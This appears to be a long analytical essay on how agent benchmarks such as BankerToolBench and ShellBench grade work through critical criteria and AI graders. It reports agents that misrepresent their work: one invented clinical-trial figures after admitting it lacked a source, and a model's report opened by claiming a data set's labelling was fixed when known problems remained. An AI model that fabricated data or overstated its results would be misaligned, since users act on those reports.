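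Truthful reporting has the highest share of gating criteria of any tag, with 66 out of 90, compared with 171 out of 391 for functional correctness. In one task, the user wants trustworthy fraud labels in a data set. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report opened by saying the labelling was fixed when known problems remained. Sonnet reported one repair, the new checks it had added, and what it could not fix without the data. Making such a criterion critical is reasonable if the user will act on the report without rereading the code. For a user who reviews every line, the extra repairs might be worth more than the careful wording.

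Nineteen models had made three attempts at each task by 13 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed between 31% and 34%, and the other 13 models passed between 9.4% and 18.9%. Heiner and colleagues estimate a margin of error of 7 to 13 percentage points for a pass rate near 50%, so chance could explain the order of the top three but not their lead over the bottom 13.

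### The same label with different effects

Other benchmarks separate critical faults from lesser ones differently. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law questions from 182 professionals, who also wrote 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. For each criterion, the professional first chooses one of six labels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then picks a number of points within that label's range, which is negative for the detrimental labels. Choosing the label first is meant to make the weights more consistent.

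Another approach is to sort criteria by the kind of harm they prevent. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of emails, listings and calendars. Ninety of these tasks have rubrics, with a total of 340 correctness criteria and 381 safety criteria, which cover whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step, such as revealing private information in an email. The safety criteria come closest to the 1989 idea of a hazardous defect, because the harm can occur even when the requested work is perfect.

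| Benchmark | What puts a criterion in the top class | Effect of failing one |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | A deliverable that fails it could not acceptably go to a client | Loses 10 points and fails the critical-criteria rule |
| Heiner and colleagues | It is the point of the task, or missing it sinks the work | The attempt fails |
| Akyürek and colleagues | The response would not adequately address the question without it | Loses 8 to 10 points |
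| Koc and colleagues | There is no top class, and every criterion is required | The attempt fails |

An answer can therefore miss something "critically important" in PRBench and still earn most of its points. In ShellBench, an agent can fail because it missed a detail that nobody called critical.

### Finding criteria that are missing

In PRBench, experts who had not written the task reviewed whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which leaves about one disputed criterion per task, as tasks have between 17 and 18 criteria on average. This is good evidence that most of the criteria belong on the list, but it does not measure whether the severity labels are right or whether the list is complete.

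The check on BankerToolBench's critical criteria has a similar limit. Bankers looked at criteria that already had a weight of 10 and asked whether they deserved it. The check could make the gate easier to pass, by demoting a criterion, but not harder, because it did not cover criteria with lower weights or faults that nobody had listed. It could therefore correct only errors that made the pass rate too low, and reviewers had to catch any that made it too high during the main review.

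Evidence from the same project suggests that experts easily overlook critical faults. In a separate exercise, bankers compared pairs of AI deliverables without a rubric and without knowing which model had made them. When the researchers later asked the bankers about points they might have forgotten, many admitted that they had missed critical checks, including whether key values in the spreadsheet were formulas. This is a good reason to use a written rubric, as Lau and colleagues argue, but bankers also write the rubrics and could overlook faults there too. At least four bankers worked on each rubric, with more time and an agent's output to study, which should reduce omissions but does not rule them out.

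Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, show why reading the listed criteria is a poor way to find the missing ones. They took 60 rubrics written by experts for two agent benchmarks and damaged copies of them in known ways, for example by deleting half of the criteria. They then measured each copy with a statistic called the content validity ratio. A panel of *N* experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and if *n* of them say yes, then

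Content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when nobody thinks the criterion is essential, to 1, when everybody does. Deleting criteria barely affected the average ratio, because those that remained were as essential as before. The number of criteria fell, but the researchers could recognise this as damage only because they had the original rubric to compare it with. Reviewers of a new rubric have nothing to compare it with. The panel consisted of five AI personas, not human experts, but a human panel's votes on one criterion at a time would not reveal missing criteria either.

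Evaluators can also look for omissions in a rubric by running several agents many times on each task and checking that the rubric covers the range of responses, as Heiner and colleagues did. This reveals faults that current agents make, but future agents may make different ones.

Reviewers could also list critical faults separately before they confer. Suppose one reviewer lists eight, another lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's faults, which suggests that six is about half of all the faults. The total would then be about 12, so the two reviewers have found ten and missed about two. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to spot. Bankers with the same training probably overlook the same things, so the true number missing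 would tend to be higher than two.

A critical criterion about the final result can also catch faults that nobody listed. One BankerToolBench task asks for a valuation of Uber based on its forecast cash flows, which the agent must discount, meaning that cash arriving later counts for less. A critical criterion requires a total within 5% of $84.5 billion. Another criterion, with a weight of only 5, requires the agent to treat each year's cash as arriving in the middle of the year. If an agent used all the banker's other assumptions, including the 12% discount rate, but treated the cash as arriving at the end of the year, its valuation would be about 5.5% lower, or $79.9 billion. That would fail the critical criterion, even though the mistake itself is rated only major.

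But reasonable work can also fail such a criterion. The banker assumed that Uber's revenue would grow by 7% a year, although it had grown by 18% in 2024. The published request gives the discount rate but not the growth rate. Unless the task's files include one, a competent analyst who expected faster growth could miss the target without making an error. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived at $174.7 billion, partly because its forecast of Uber's 2031 earnings was about twice the banker's. Its workbook also contained no formulas, so it would have failed the critical-criteria rule anyway.

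### Too many critical criteria, or too few

In one ShellBench task, a single required criterion caused most attempts to fail. The agent has to recommend a restaurant that suits a group's budget, diets and travel times, and name the files that support its choice. In tests between 7 November and 2 December 2026, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 (26%) met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because the answer did not name the required sources. If naming them had not been required for a pass, the pass rate would have been 87%.

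The user asked for the files, and anyone who wants to check the recommendation needs them, but someone who only wants a place to have dinner may be satisfied without them. Both pass rates are correct and measure different things, but a reader who sees only the 26% would probably conclude that agents are bad at choosing restaurants. Similar source criteria appear in 77 of the 90 tasks with rubrics, so the decision to require them may affect the results of the whole benchmark.

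If too few criteria are critical, bad work passes. In sudo L7, an attempt can pass while missing every major criterion, and tasks have between 10 and 11 of these on average. But making them all critical would sharply lower the pass rate. If failures were independent and every task had the average of about six critical criteria, Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate of 52.2% would correspond to meeting each one about 90% of the time. Adding the major criteria would bring the total to about 17 per task, and at the same 90% the pass rate would fall to about 17%. The drop would be smaller if failures clustered in the same attempts, but reclassifying one group of criteria could still change the result more than replacing the model.

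Evaluators can also mark the right number of criteria as critical but choose the wrong ones. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with their AI panel's view of which criteria were essential. The comparison was possible for 48 of the 60 rubrics, and in ten of those the experts tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential. The experts may have been right and the panel wrong, since the panel knew only the written request. Still, the result is a reason to have a second group of professionals assign severity labels without seeing the first group's choices, because people asked only to approve existing labels are more likely to agree with them.

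### Choosing tasks that models fail

Heiner and colleagues began every sudo L7 task with a point where a leading model had failed. This is an efficient way to find faults worth testing for. It also avoids filling a benchmark with tasks that every model passes, but it lowers the pass rates.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 800 out of 1,000 ordinary requests and has a 25% chance of succeeding on each of the other 200. Its pass rate is 85%. If evaluators keep only the requests it fails on the first try, they will have about 150, all from those 200. If they retest the agent on those 150, it will pass about 25%.

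The selection can also distort comparisons. Suppose a second agent has the same 85% pass rate, but the requests it finds difficult are unrelated to the first agent's. It will pass about 85% of the 150 selected tasks and appear far better than the first agent, although the two are equally good overall. Newer models may gain this advantage if the authors selected tasks based on older models' failures. Heiner and colleagues tried to limit the problem by running several agents and checking that each task was difficult for more than one of them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the selected tasks are still harder than usual for every agent.

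Lau and colleagues chose their mix of tasks differently, based on surveys of how often bankers do each kind of work and how long it takes, rather than on an agent's failures. Those failures could still influence the rubrics, because each author wrote the criteria after studying one agent's output, and reviewers had to watch for criteria that fitted that output too closely.

Claude Fable 5.2's 52.2% is therefore its pass rate on requests chosen because a leading model had trouble with them. Its pass rate on a company's everyday requests could be much higher. To find out, the company would need to sample its own requests before any agent had tried them, and have its engineers decide in advance which faults they would not accept.

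## How much does grading error distort a rule that allows no critical failure?

When a rule allows no critical failure, one wrong verdict on a critical criterion can change the result for the whole output. The best-studied AI graders agree with human experts on nearly nine verdicts in ten, about as often as two experts agree with each other. That level of agreement is enough for many purposes, but an output that meets all ten of its critical criteria passes only if the grader judges all ten correctly.

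### How an AI grader checks a workbook

Lau and colleagues grade with Gandalf, an AI agent that runs in the same environment as the agent it grades. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains the design. Like the grader in Singh and colleagues' benchmark, Gandalf opens the files, runs code and justifies each verdict. It can use the same data tools as the graded agent, but it cannot alter the work. The benchmark's designers also give it a guide to the field's conventions, which they write once for all tasks.

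One BankerToolBench criterion requires combined earnings per share of about $2.70, $3.74 and $4.74 in the first three years, each within five cents. The grader can find the cells, divide combined income by combined shares itself, and compare the results. Another criterion requires a working sensitivity table, which shows how a result changes with the inputs. To check that, the grader has to read the formulas behind the cells.

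The grader in sudo L7 also reads the record of everything the agent did, so it can check whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. For 44 of the 60 tasks, Heiner and colleagues run automated checks, mostly the code's own tests, and give the grader the output as evidence. They add the rubric to the container only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read it.

### How often AI graders are right

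Gandalf grades about as accurately as one experienced banker. In a test, two such bankers independently graded agents' work from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. Gandalf matched the settled verdicts 88.2% of the time. The two bankers matched them 90.9% and 85.8% of the time, though these scores are somewhat inflated because the bankers' own grades contributed to the verdicts. The two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time, but that figure is not quite comparable with Gandalf's 88.2%, because settled verdicts should contain fewer mistakes than one banker's.

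Lau and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders' agreement exceeds what chance would produce given how often each says "met", with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gandalf's kappa was 0.76, because chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. The two bankers' kappa was 0.69.

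Three other benchmarks have similar studies:

| Benchmark | Verdicts compared | Agreement with humans | Unmet criteria wrongly passed | Met criteria wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | 1,356 | 88.2% | 18.6% | 6.7% |
| ShellBench | 278 | 89.9% | 12 of 76 | 16 of 202 |
| iOSWorld, main judge | 1,094 | 86% | 79 in all | 69 in all |
| sudo L7, three candidate graders | 293 | 85–86% | Not reported | Not reported |

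In the sudo L7 study, a second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of verdicts. Where all three AI graders had given the same verdict, both engineers saw it before deciding, which may have raised every agreement figure. The grader that produced the published results, GPT-6 Sol, was not one of the three. The engineers also chose the better of two attempts in 15 pairs. Gemini 4 Argon made the same choice as the first engineer in 14 pairs and GPT-6 Astra in only 9, although the two were almost equally accurate on single criteria. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that graders with equal accuracy on criteria may not judge whole outputs equally well.

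A grader's design can make it too lenient. Jang and colleagues tried a judge that checked each screenshot separately and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot appeared to show it. In a run of 50 steps, this judge had up to 50 chances to pass a criterion by mistake. It wrongly passed 188 criteria, more than twice as many as the main judge, and gave an average score of 83%, compared with 70% from the human graders.

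The pass rate also depends on which model does the grading. Jang and colleagues had six models judge the same 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, of which people had passed 35.2%. GPT-5.4 Mini, the grader used for their published results, passed 39.1% of the runs. The larger GPT-5.4 passed 20.3%, because it rejected 27 runs that people had accepted and accepted only one that they had rejected.

### What the errors do to a gate

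Suppose a grader checks the ten critical criteria in the merger-model rubric. Each verdict has an 88.2% chance of being right, whether or not the workbook meets the criterion, and errors are independent. A flawless workbook passes only if all ten verdicts are right, which happens 28% of the time (0.882¹⁰). Workbook A, which has one critical fault, passes only if the grader misses the fault and gets the other nine verdicts right, which happens about 4% of the time (0.118 × 0.882⁹).

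Gandalf's errors are not symmetric. It marks 93.3% of met criteria as met, so it rejects good work less often than the simple calculation assumes, but it also marks 18.6% of unmet criteria as met. Its accuracy varies by category too. It was 91.5% on technical correctness but only 83.5% on instruction following, the lowest of the six categories, where it passed 39.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed. The same calculation with these measured rates gives quite different answers:

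| Error rates used | Flawless workbook passes | Workbook with one critical fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| 88.2% right on every criterion | 28% | 4% |
| Gandalf, all criteria | 50% | 10% |
| Gandalf, technical correctness | 69% | 9% |
| Gandalf, instruction following | 51% | 22% |

Wrong passes and wrong failures can offset each other in the overall pass rate. If 20 of 100 workbooks are flawless and the other 80 each have one critical fault, Gandalf, at its overall error rates, would pass about ten of the flawless workbooks and eight of the faulty ones. The reported pass rate would be about 18%, close to the correct 20%, but nearly half of the workbooks that passed would contain a critical fault. That might not matter to an evaluator comparing agents, but it would matter to a bank that used the gate to decide which workbooks to send.

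When nearly all the work is bad, mistakenly failing some good work hardly affects the conclusion. The highest critical-criteria pass rate in BankerToolBench was 2% in April 2026. Even if the grader had rejected half of the deliverables that should have passed, the corrected rate would be only about 4%.

Human graders have the same difficulty. The two bankers in the study agreed on 84.6% of verdicts, which is what we would expect if each were right about 92% of the time and they made their mistakes independently. A banker with that accuracy, working alone, would pass a flawless workbook only about 42% of the time.

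### What the same errors do to a mean score

Grading errors distort a mean score less, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel. In iOSWorld, the main judge wrongly passed 79 of 1,094 criteria and wrongly failed 69, a net error of ten criteria, or about one percentage point. Under a rule that requires every criterion, each of the 69 wrong failures could still have caused a run to fail.

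With Gandalf's error rates and equal weights, the expected score is

Expected score = 0.933 × (true share met) + 0.186 × (1 − true share met)

The rates in the study imply that agents really met about 57% of the criteria, which the formula turns into a score of about 61%. The errors cancel when the true share is about 74%. Agents below that share score too high, and agents above it score too low. This shrinks the differences between agents, so a true gap of ten points becomes about seven and a half. Workbook A, whose correct score is 98%, would score about 92%.

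Adding tasks averages out the random variation but does not remove these distortions. If the errors are independent, the random variation is roughly three points on one workbook with 150 criteria and less than half a point on an average over 100 tasks.

Lau and colleagues tested how grading errors affect their ranking by running 500 simulations with the error rates they had measured for each category. GPT-5.4 came first and GPT-5.2 second every time, and only the models in third to fifth place changed order. They assumed that errors were independent and did not report how errors affect the critical-criteria pass rate.

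### When the assumptions fail

Errors probably cluster, because a grader that overlooks a hidden sheet or misreads the units will get several related criteria wrong. If Gandalf wrongly fails 6.7% of met criteria, the share of flawless workbooks that pass all ten checks could be as low as 33%, if no two errors fall in the same workbook, or as high as 93%, if the errors always occur together. The 50% in the table is for independent errors.

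The iOSWorld results suggest that grading errors cluster. The main judge wrongly failed roughly 9% of met criteria, and runs averaged between eight and nine criteria. If these errors were independent, more than half of the runs that met every criterion would have had at least one wrongly failed, and the judge should have passed far fewer runs than people did. It passed slightly more. Errors may cluster because clear successes are easier to grade. The judge also wrote its overall verdict before its verdicts on the criteria, so it may have made the later verdicts match.

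Accuracy on critical criteria may also differ from the overall figure. Lau and colleagues break their results down by category but not by weight. Many critical criteria concern figures and formulas, which suggests that the 69% in the table is a better guide to them than the 28%. In iOSWorld, the judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections but erred on about 15% of those about what the agent had reported. Checking that a balance sheet balances is more like checking taps and selections, while judging whether a memo explains the main risk is more like judging what the agent reported.

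### Checks that accept bad work

A grader can apply a criterion correctly and still pass bad work if the criterion or test is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such problems. The checklist covers whether only an agent with the ability under test can complete a task, whether a positive result means success, and whether the benchmark's limitations are reported. For AI graders, it calls for evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with humans.

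Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found flaws in how seven of them judged success. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result was an unchanged database. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test inputs missed too many cases.

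More recent audits show that the problem persists. *Veritas* (2026) tested official checkers by feeding them work known to be right or wrong. In Agents' Last Exam, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the checkers for 33 of 146 tasks accepted an agent that nearly succeeded, although they rejected one that did nothing. Near misses are a hard test for a gate because the work looks finished but contains one decisive fault. These figures count faulty checkers, so they do not show how many published results were wrong.

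Other audits found checks that were too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures on five benchmarks and attributed 15.3% of them to checkers that rejected acceptable work or to broken tasks. The rate depended heavily on the checking method. Matching answers against an expected text wrongly rejected 21.7% of the audited cases in WebArena, while the audit found no errors in 24 WorkArena cases checked by programs that inspect the final state. The audit covered only failures, so it could not find bad work that had passed.

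Software tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working code. It recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. By July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken as well.

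*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simple way to recognise an overly strict test. If the tests would reject most of the solutions written by five competent developers who were given the request but could not see the tests, the fault lies with the task. One could ask a similar question about a critical criterion that requires one particular valuation.

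### Repeated grading, human review and unresolved verdicts

The cheapest remedy is to grade each criterion three times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict is right 88.2% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 96% of the time, and a flawless workbook passes all ten checks 68% of the time instead of 28%. Gandalf costs about $0.50 and takes about seven minutes per task, so three runs would cost about $1.50.

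The gain from combining verdicts depends on the graders making different mistakes. Repeated grading should help with MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, because its grader changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of the 500 tasks that *Veritas* examined. Repetition does little when a model misunderstands a criterion the same way every time. Using different models can help, but they may also differ in strictness. In one experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), a paper on tracing faults from agents' records, three graders accepted 97%, 72% and 91% of the same answers, and the majority accepted 91%. A majority vote stops one unusual grader from deciding the result, but it can still be wrong.

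Evaluators can also pay for a stronger grading model. In the BankerToolBench study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised agreement from 88.2% to 89.5%, at $2.72 per task. Repeated grading also leaves less money for other uses. Heiner and colleagues first graded one attempt at each task three times, then switched to grading three attempts once each. This better shows how much the agent's performance varies, but each attempt's result then depends on a single grader, who may be wrong.

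Human review of the outputs that fail the gate would correct many grading errors. In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues asked annotators to grade a sample of criteria without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. The annotators agreed with 64 of the grader's 80 fail verdicts, but with only 10 of its 17 fail verdicts on safety criteria. Any of the other seven could have failed an otherwise sound attempt. Reviewers can save time by stopping at the first failure they confirm, because one is enough to fail the output. They still have many outputs to review when an agent fails most tasks, and they may defer to the grader if they see its reasoning first.

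Reviewing only the failures also lets more bad work through. With Gandalf's error rates, the grader misses the fault in a workbook with one critical fault 18.6% of the time. The workbook passes only about 10% of the time, because in many of those cases the grader wrongly fails another criterion. If a reviewer corrects only the wrong failures, the chance of passing rises to 18.6%. To avoid this, reviewers need to check all the critical criteria on any output they are about to reinstate, and on a sample of the outputs that passed.

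For criteria with a numerical answer, evaluators can use human graders only for the hard cases. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a process that uses a strict automatic match first, then a more lenient AI grader, and finally a person who checks short extracts. The AI grader recognised 70 of 72 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. This process could suit a criterion that gives a target figure and a margin, but it would be less useful for judging whether a method is appropriate.

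A grader can also return "unresolved" when the evidence is unclear. In ShellBench, an attempt is unresolved if no criterion fails but at least one is ambiguous. Koc and colleagues count unresolved attempts as not passing, which is cautious but lowers the pass rate. If 40 of 100 outputs pass, 50 fail and 10 are unresolved, the true pass rate could be from 40% to 50%, and reporting that range is more informative than reporting either figure alone.

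Allowing an unresolved verdict helps only if the grader uses it for the cases it is likely to get wrong. Of the 40,871 ShellBench attempts that met every correctness criterion, only ten were unresolved because of an ambiguous safety criterion. The annotators disagreed with 7 of the 17 safety failures sampled, which suggests that the grader often returned a definite verdict that was wrong.

Evaluators who want to know how far to trust a gate can have experts grade a sample of whole outputs. This gives the share of acceptable outputs that the grader passes, *a*, and the share of unacceptable ones that it passes, *b*. The reported pass rate can then be corrected:

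Estimated true pass rate = (reported pass rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the example with 100 workbooks, *a* is 50% and *b* is 10%, so the reported 18% becomes 20%. The correction takes expert time, and a small sample gives unreliable values of *a* and *b*. The correction also applies only to the overall rate, so someone still has to inspect the 18 workbooks to find the eight with a critical fault.

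## Why does passing every critical criterion not make an output fit for use?

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes, and a workbook really does meet all ten of its critical criteria. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. An output that fails any critical criterion is unacceptable.
2. This output fails no critical criterion.
3. Therefore, this output is acceptable.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the first premise covers only outputs that have a critical fault. Similarly, a car will not start without fuel, but a car with fuel will still not start if its battery is flat. An output must be free of critical faults to be acceptable, but that is not sufficient. Inferring that it is sufficient is a fallacy called denying the antecedent.

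The argument would be valid with the added premise that every unacceptable output fails at least one critical criterion. The bankers who reviewed BankerToolBench's critical criteria confirmed only the first premise, and Lau and colleagues do not assume the added one. They warn that passing all the critical criteria "merely implies lack of critical failures, not client-readiness", and that even a deliverable scoring above 95% may not be client-ready.

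An output must pass every critical criterion to be fit for use, so the pass rate still sets an upper limit on the share of outputs that are fit. If 2% of an agent's outputs pass and the grading is correct, between 0% and 2% are fit for use.

### Small faults in large numbers

Experts label faults one at a time. A missing dollar sign or an extra blank row does not ruin a workbook, so neither is critical. But Workbook B, which scored 19%, has 140 lesser faults, and together they make it unfit for a banker to send.

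Small faults take time to repair. Bankers needed five hours on average to do a BankerToolBench task from scratch. If an analyst spent just over two minutes finding and fixing each of 140 faults, the repairs would also take five hours, and the agent would have saved no time.

Small numerical errors can also compound. Suppose a valuation multiplies five estimates and each is 2% too high. A senior banker might accept any one of these errors, but the result is about 10% too high (1.02⁵ = 1.104). A gate that allowed each estimate a 5% margin would miss this unless it also included a critical criterion for the final value.

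Other faults don't change any figures but make the work look careless. One BankerToolBench pitch deck used Netflix's red as a main accent colour, although the rubric called for the bank's standard blue. A client who notices the wrong colours, two misspelled names and a misaligned table may doubt the numbers.

Evaluators can limit this problem by capping the number of lesser failures, as inspectors could under the 1989 standard.

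### Faults nobody wrote down

A gate covers only the faults its designers thought to list. In the BankerToolBench task about Raytheon buying General Dynamics, the banker calculated that the deal would raise Raytheon's earnings per share by 14.5%, to $5.56. The agent running GPT-5.4 got 15.2% and $5.66. Its earnings per share figure was within 2% of the banker's, so someone who checked only the answer would probably have been satisfied.

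But Raytheon's own balance sheet in that workbook was out by $1.8 billion. The agent had left out minority interest, the part of Raytheon's subsidiaries that other investors own. The rubric required the balance sheet to balance, so the grader caught the error, and the workbook scored 54%. Without that criterion, the results would not have shown the error.

In another merger model, the agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. Pre-tax profit rises by $75 million either way, so the model would have passed a criterion that checked only earnings. But the error overstates revenue and distorts every ratio based on revenue. Here too the rubric caught the error, because it included a criterion on how the savings flow through the accounts.

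Newer models make mistakes that are just as easy to leave off a list of criteria. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 21 banking and private-equity tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that mattered to the decision and then did not act on it. A criterion can catch a wrong input only if it states which of several conflicting sources is right, and neglected evidence only if it states what the evidence should have changed.

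Rubric authors have good reason to leave out rare faults, because the list would otherwise never end, but together those faults can affect many outputs. Suppose a rubric omits 20 serious faults, each appearing independently in 3% of outputs. About 46% of outputs would contain at least one of these faults (1 − 0.97²⁰), and the gate would not reject any output because of them.

### Qualities of the whole deliverable

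Many criteria examine a single figure, cell or slide, but some qualities depend on how the parts fit together.

One problem that criteria can miss is inconsistency between figures. In BankerToolBench, a deck pitching a company to possible buyers gave the company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The rubric caught the conflict because one criterion required the two figures to match. Separate checks on each figure might have missed it. For example, both would pass if the correct figure were $195 billion and the rubric allowed a 5% margin.

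Naming every possible conflict takes many criteria. If 30 figures each appear in four places, checking that they all match takes 90 comparisons. An author could instead write one general criterion requiring all figures to agree, but then the grader has to find the conflicts. In the accuracy test, Gandalf wrongly passed 22.7% of the unmet criteria on internal consistency. The difficulty grows with the number of files, and 36% of BankerToolBench tasks ask for a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a PDF together.

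Another such quality is whether a financial model's results update when the user changes an input. In one task, a banker wanted to know whether buying PagerDuty would raise or lower Datadog's earnings per share. The model had to cover payment in cash, in shares, or half in each. The agent running GPT-5.4 did the calculations in a Python script and copied the results into the workbook as plain numbers, so nothing else would have updated if the banker had changed the purchase price. The agent had written a function for inserting formulas but never used it.

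That workbook's score of 22% reflected its poor quality. But a rubric that checked only the displayed values could have passed a workbook of hardcoded numbers if the numbers were correct.

Live formulas do not guarantee a working model either. The Raytheon request requires three drop-down menus, which set the tax structure, the treatment of the target's debt and the accounting basis. Each menu has two options, so the model has eight possible combinations. A criterion with a single target figure tests only one of them, so the model could pass it and still give wrong answers for the other seven.

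Readers also need to know how far they can trust the work. In another task, the user asked for a table comparing several drugs, with sources in the footnotes. The agent found no company filings on one of them, eblasakimab, and acknowledged in its messages that it needed a firmer source. It then made up specific clinical-trial results and put them in the table. That row would have met a criterion that only required data for every drug.

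A reader who discovers one invented figure has reason to check everything else in the document. Lau and colleagues used an AI model to help classify where failed attempts first went wrong. Fabricated or ungrounded data accounted for 13% of the classified failures for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Gates that a blank file can pass

Sometimes every critical criterion is a prohibition. For example, if a report must not reveal confidential information, contradict itself or make unsupported claims, a blank page meets all three requirements.

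Criteria that sound positive can have the same weakness. A program that applied the wording literally would pass a blank workbook on two of the three critical criteria that Lau and colleagues quote from the Raytheon rubric. The first requires every calculated value to be a formula, and a blank workbook has no calculated values. The second requires total assets to equal total liabilities plus equity, and both sides are zero. Only the third, that the money raised and the money spent both come to about $122.6 billion, requires the workbook to contain anything. A sensible grader would probably fail the blank workbook on all three.

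In BankerToolBench, unlike in the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that does nothing scores zero, because it leaves no files to grade.

An agent can also avoid faults by committing to very little. A memo without a recommendation cannot recommend the wrong deal, and a valuation of "between $20 billion and $200 billion" is unlikely to be wrong. Evaluators can guard against this by making the point of the task a critical criterion, as Heiner and colleagues do with the "crux" in sudo L7. Even then, an agent might answer the main question correctly but supply too little analysis for anyone to rely on the answer.

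### What 21 bankers thought of the outputs

Lau and colleagues also collected readiness ratings, which are professionals' overall judgments made without the rubric. Twenty-one bankers made 172 evaluations of work by agents running GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. For each deliverable, they answered three questions:

- How close is it to something you would send to your vice president or managing director?
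- Would you work from it or start from scratch?
- If you submitted it unchanged to your boss or client, how likely is a bad outcome, such as harsh feedback or a lost deal?

The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reproduces the chart of their answers. The readiness ratings were:

| Readiness rating | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Sendable as is | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
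| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

The first question is about senior colleagues, but Lau and colleagues summarise the result by saying that none of the outputs were client-ready. This is reasonable, since a banker who would not send something to their boss is unlikely to send it to a client. If some outputs had earned the top rating, though, they might still have needed a senior banker's changes before going to a client.

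Work that is unfit to send can still be useful. In 69% of evaluations, the banker would have worked from the output instead of starting over, but 32% of the ratings were "moderate edits" or better. So in at least 37% of evaluations, the banker would have built on an output they rated as needing major rework or worse.

In 55% of evaluations, the banker put the chance of a bad outcome above 99%. A bad outcome could be anything from a manager's harsh comments to the loss of a deal, so these answers do not show how often the bankers expected serious harm.

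The Decoder's headline overstates the size of the exercise. About 500 bankers contributed to the project, but only 21 gave these ratings. The article also describes 16% of GPT-5.4's outputs as acceptable to bankers as a starting point, but that figure is the share that scored above a threshold of 80%.

The true share of sendable outputs may be above zero even though there were none in the 172 evaluations. If the evaluations were independent, the share could be as high as about 1.7% and there would still be a 5% chance of finding none. Some deliverables were rated more than once, so the evaluations were not fully independent and the uncertainty is somewhat greater.

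### Too few passing outputs to test the gate

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 passed every critical criterion on 2% of BankerToolBench's 100 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on none, and each of the other seven models did so on 1%.

There are too few passing outputs to show how often an output that passes the gate is client-ready. If the deliverables in the readiness study were typical, only two or three of the 172 evaluations were of an output that had passed, and Lau and colleagues do not report those ratings separately. Even if there were three and none was client-ready, that would not rule out that half of all passing outputs are, because three in a row would then fall short 12.5% of the time.

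The case against treating the gate as sufficient rests instead on the argument above and on the judgment of the experts who built the benchmark. To measure directly what share of gate-passing outputs are sendable, to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 96 gate-passing outputs. At a pass rate of 2%, they would have to generate about 4,800 outputs to get that many.

A cheaper test would start with the bankers' own deliverables, which should pass every critical criterion. Researchers could add more and more non-critical faults and ask other bankers at what point they would no longer send the work.

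In about 22 of the 172 evaluations, the banker judged that the deliverable needed only light edits. If no more than about three evaluations concerned outputs that had passed every critical criterion, most of those 22 deliverables had failed at least one. Some may have had a serious fault that was quick to fix. In other cases, the banker may have missed the fault, or the AI grader may have been wrong.

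### Would a complete rubric close the gap?

A defender of gates could blame these examples on bad rubrics rather than on gates. If frozen numbers and conflicting revenue figures make work unacceptable, the rubric should list them as unacceptable, as BankerToolBench's rubrics did. If the critical criteria covered everything that could make an output unfit, passing them all would be enough to make the output fit for use.

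This is logically correct, and better rubrics can close part of the gap. A rubric can limit the number of major failures, require figures to match across files, and require the output to achieve its purpose. A single critical criterion, such as "A managing director would send this without changes", could even close the whole gap. But the grader would then be giving a readiness rating, and the checklist would no longer replace professional judgment.

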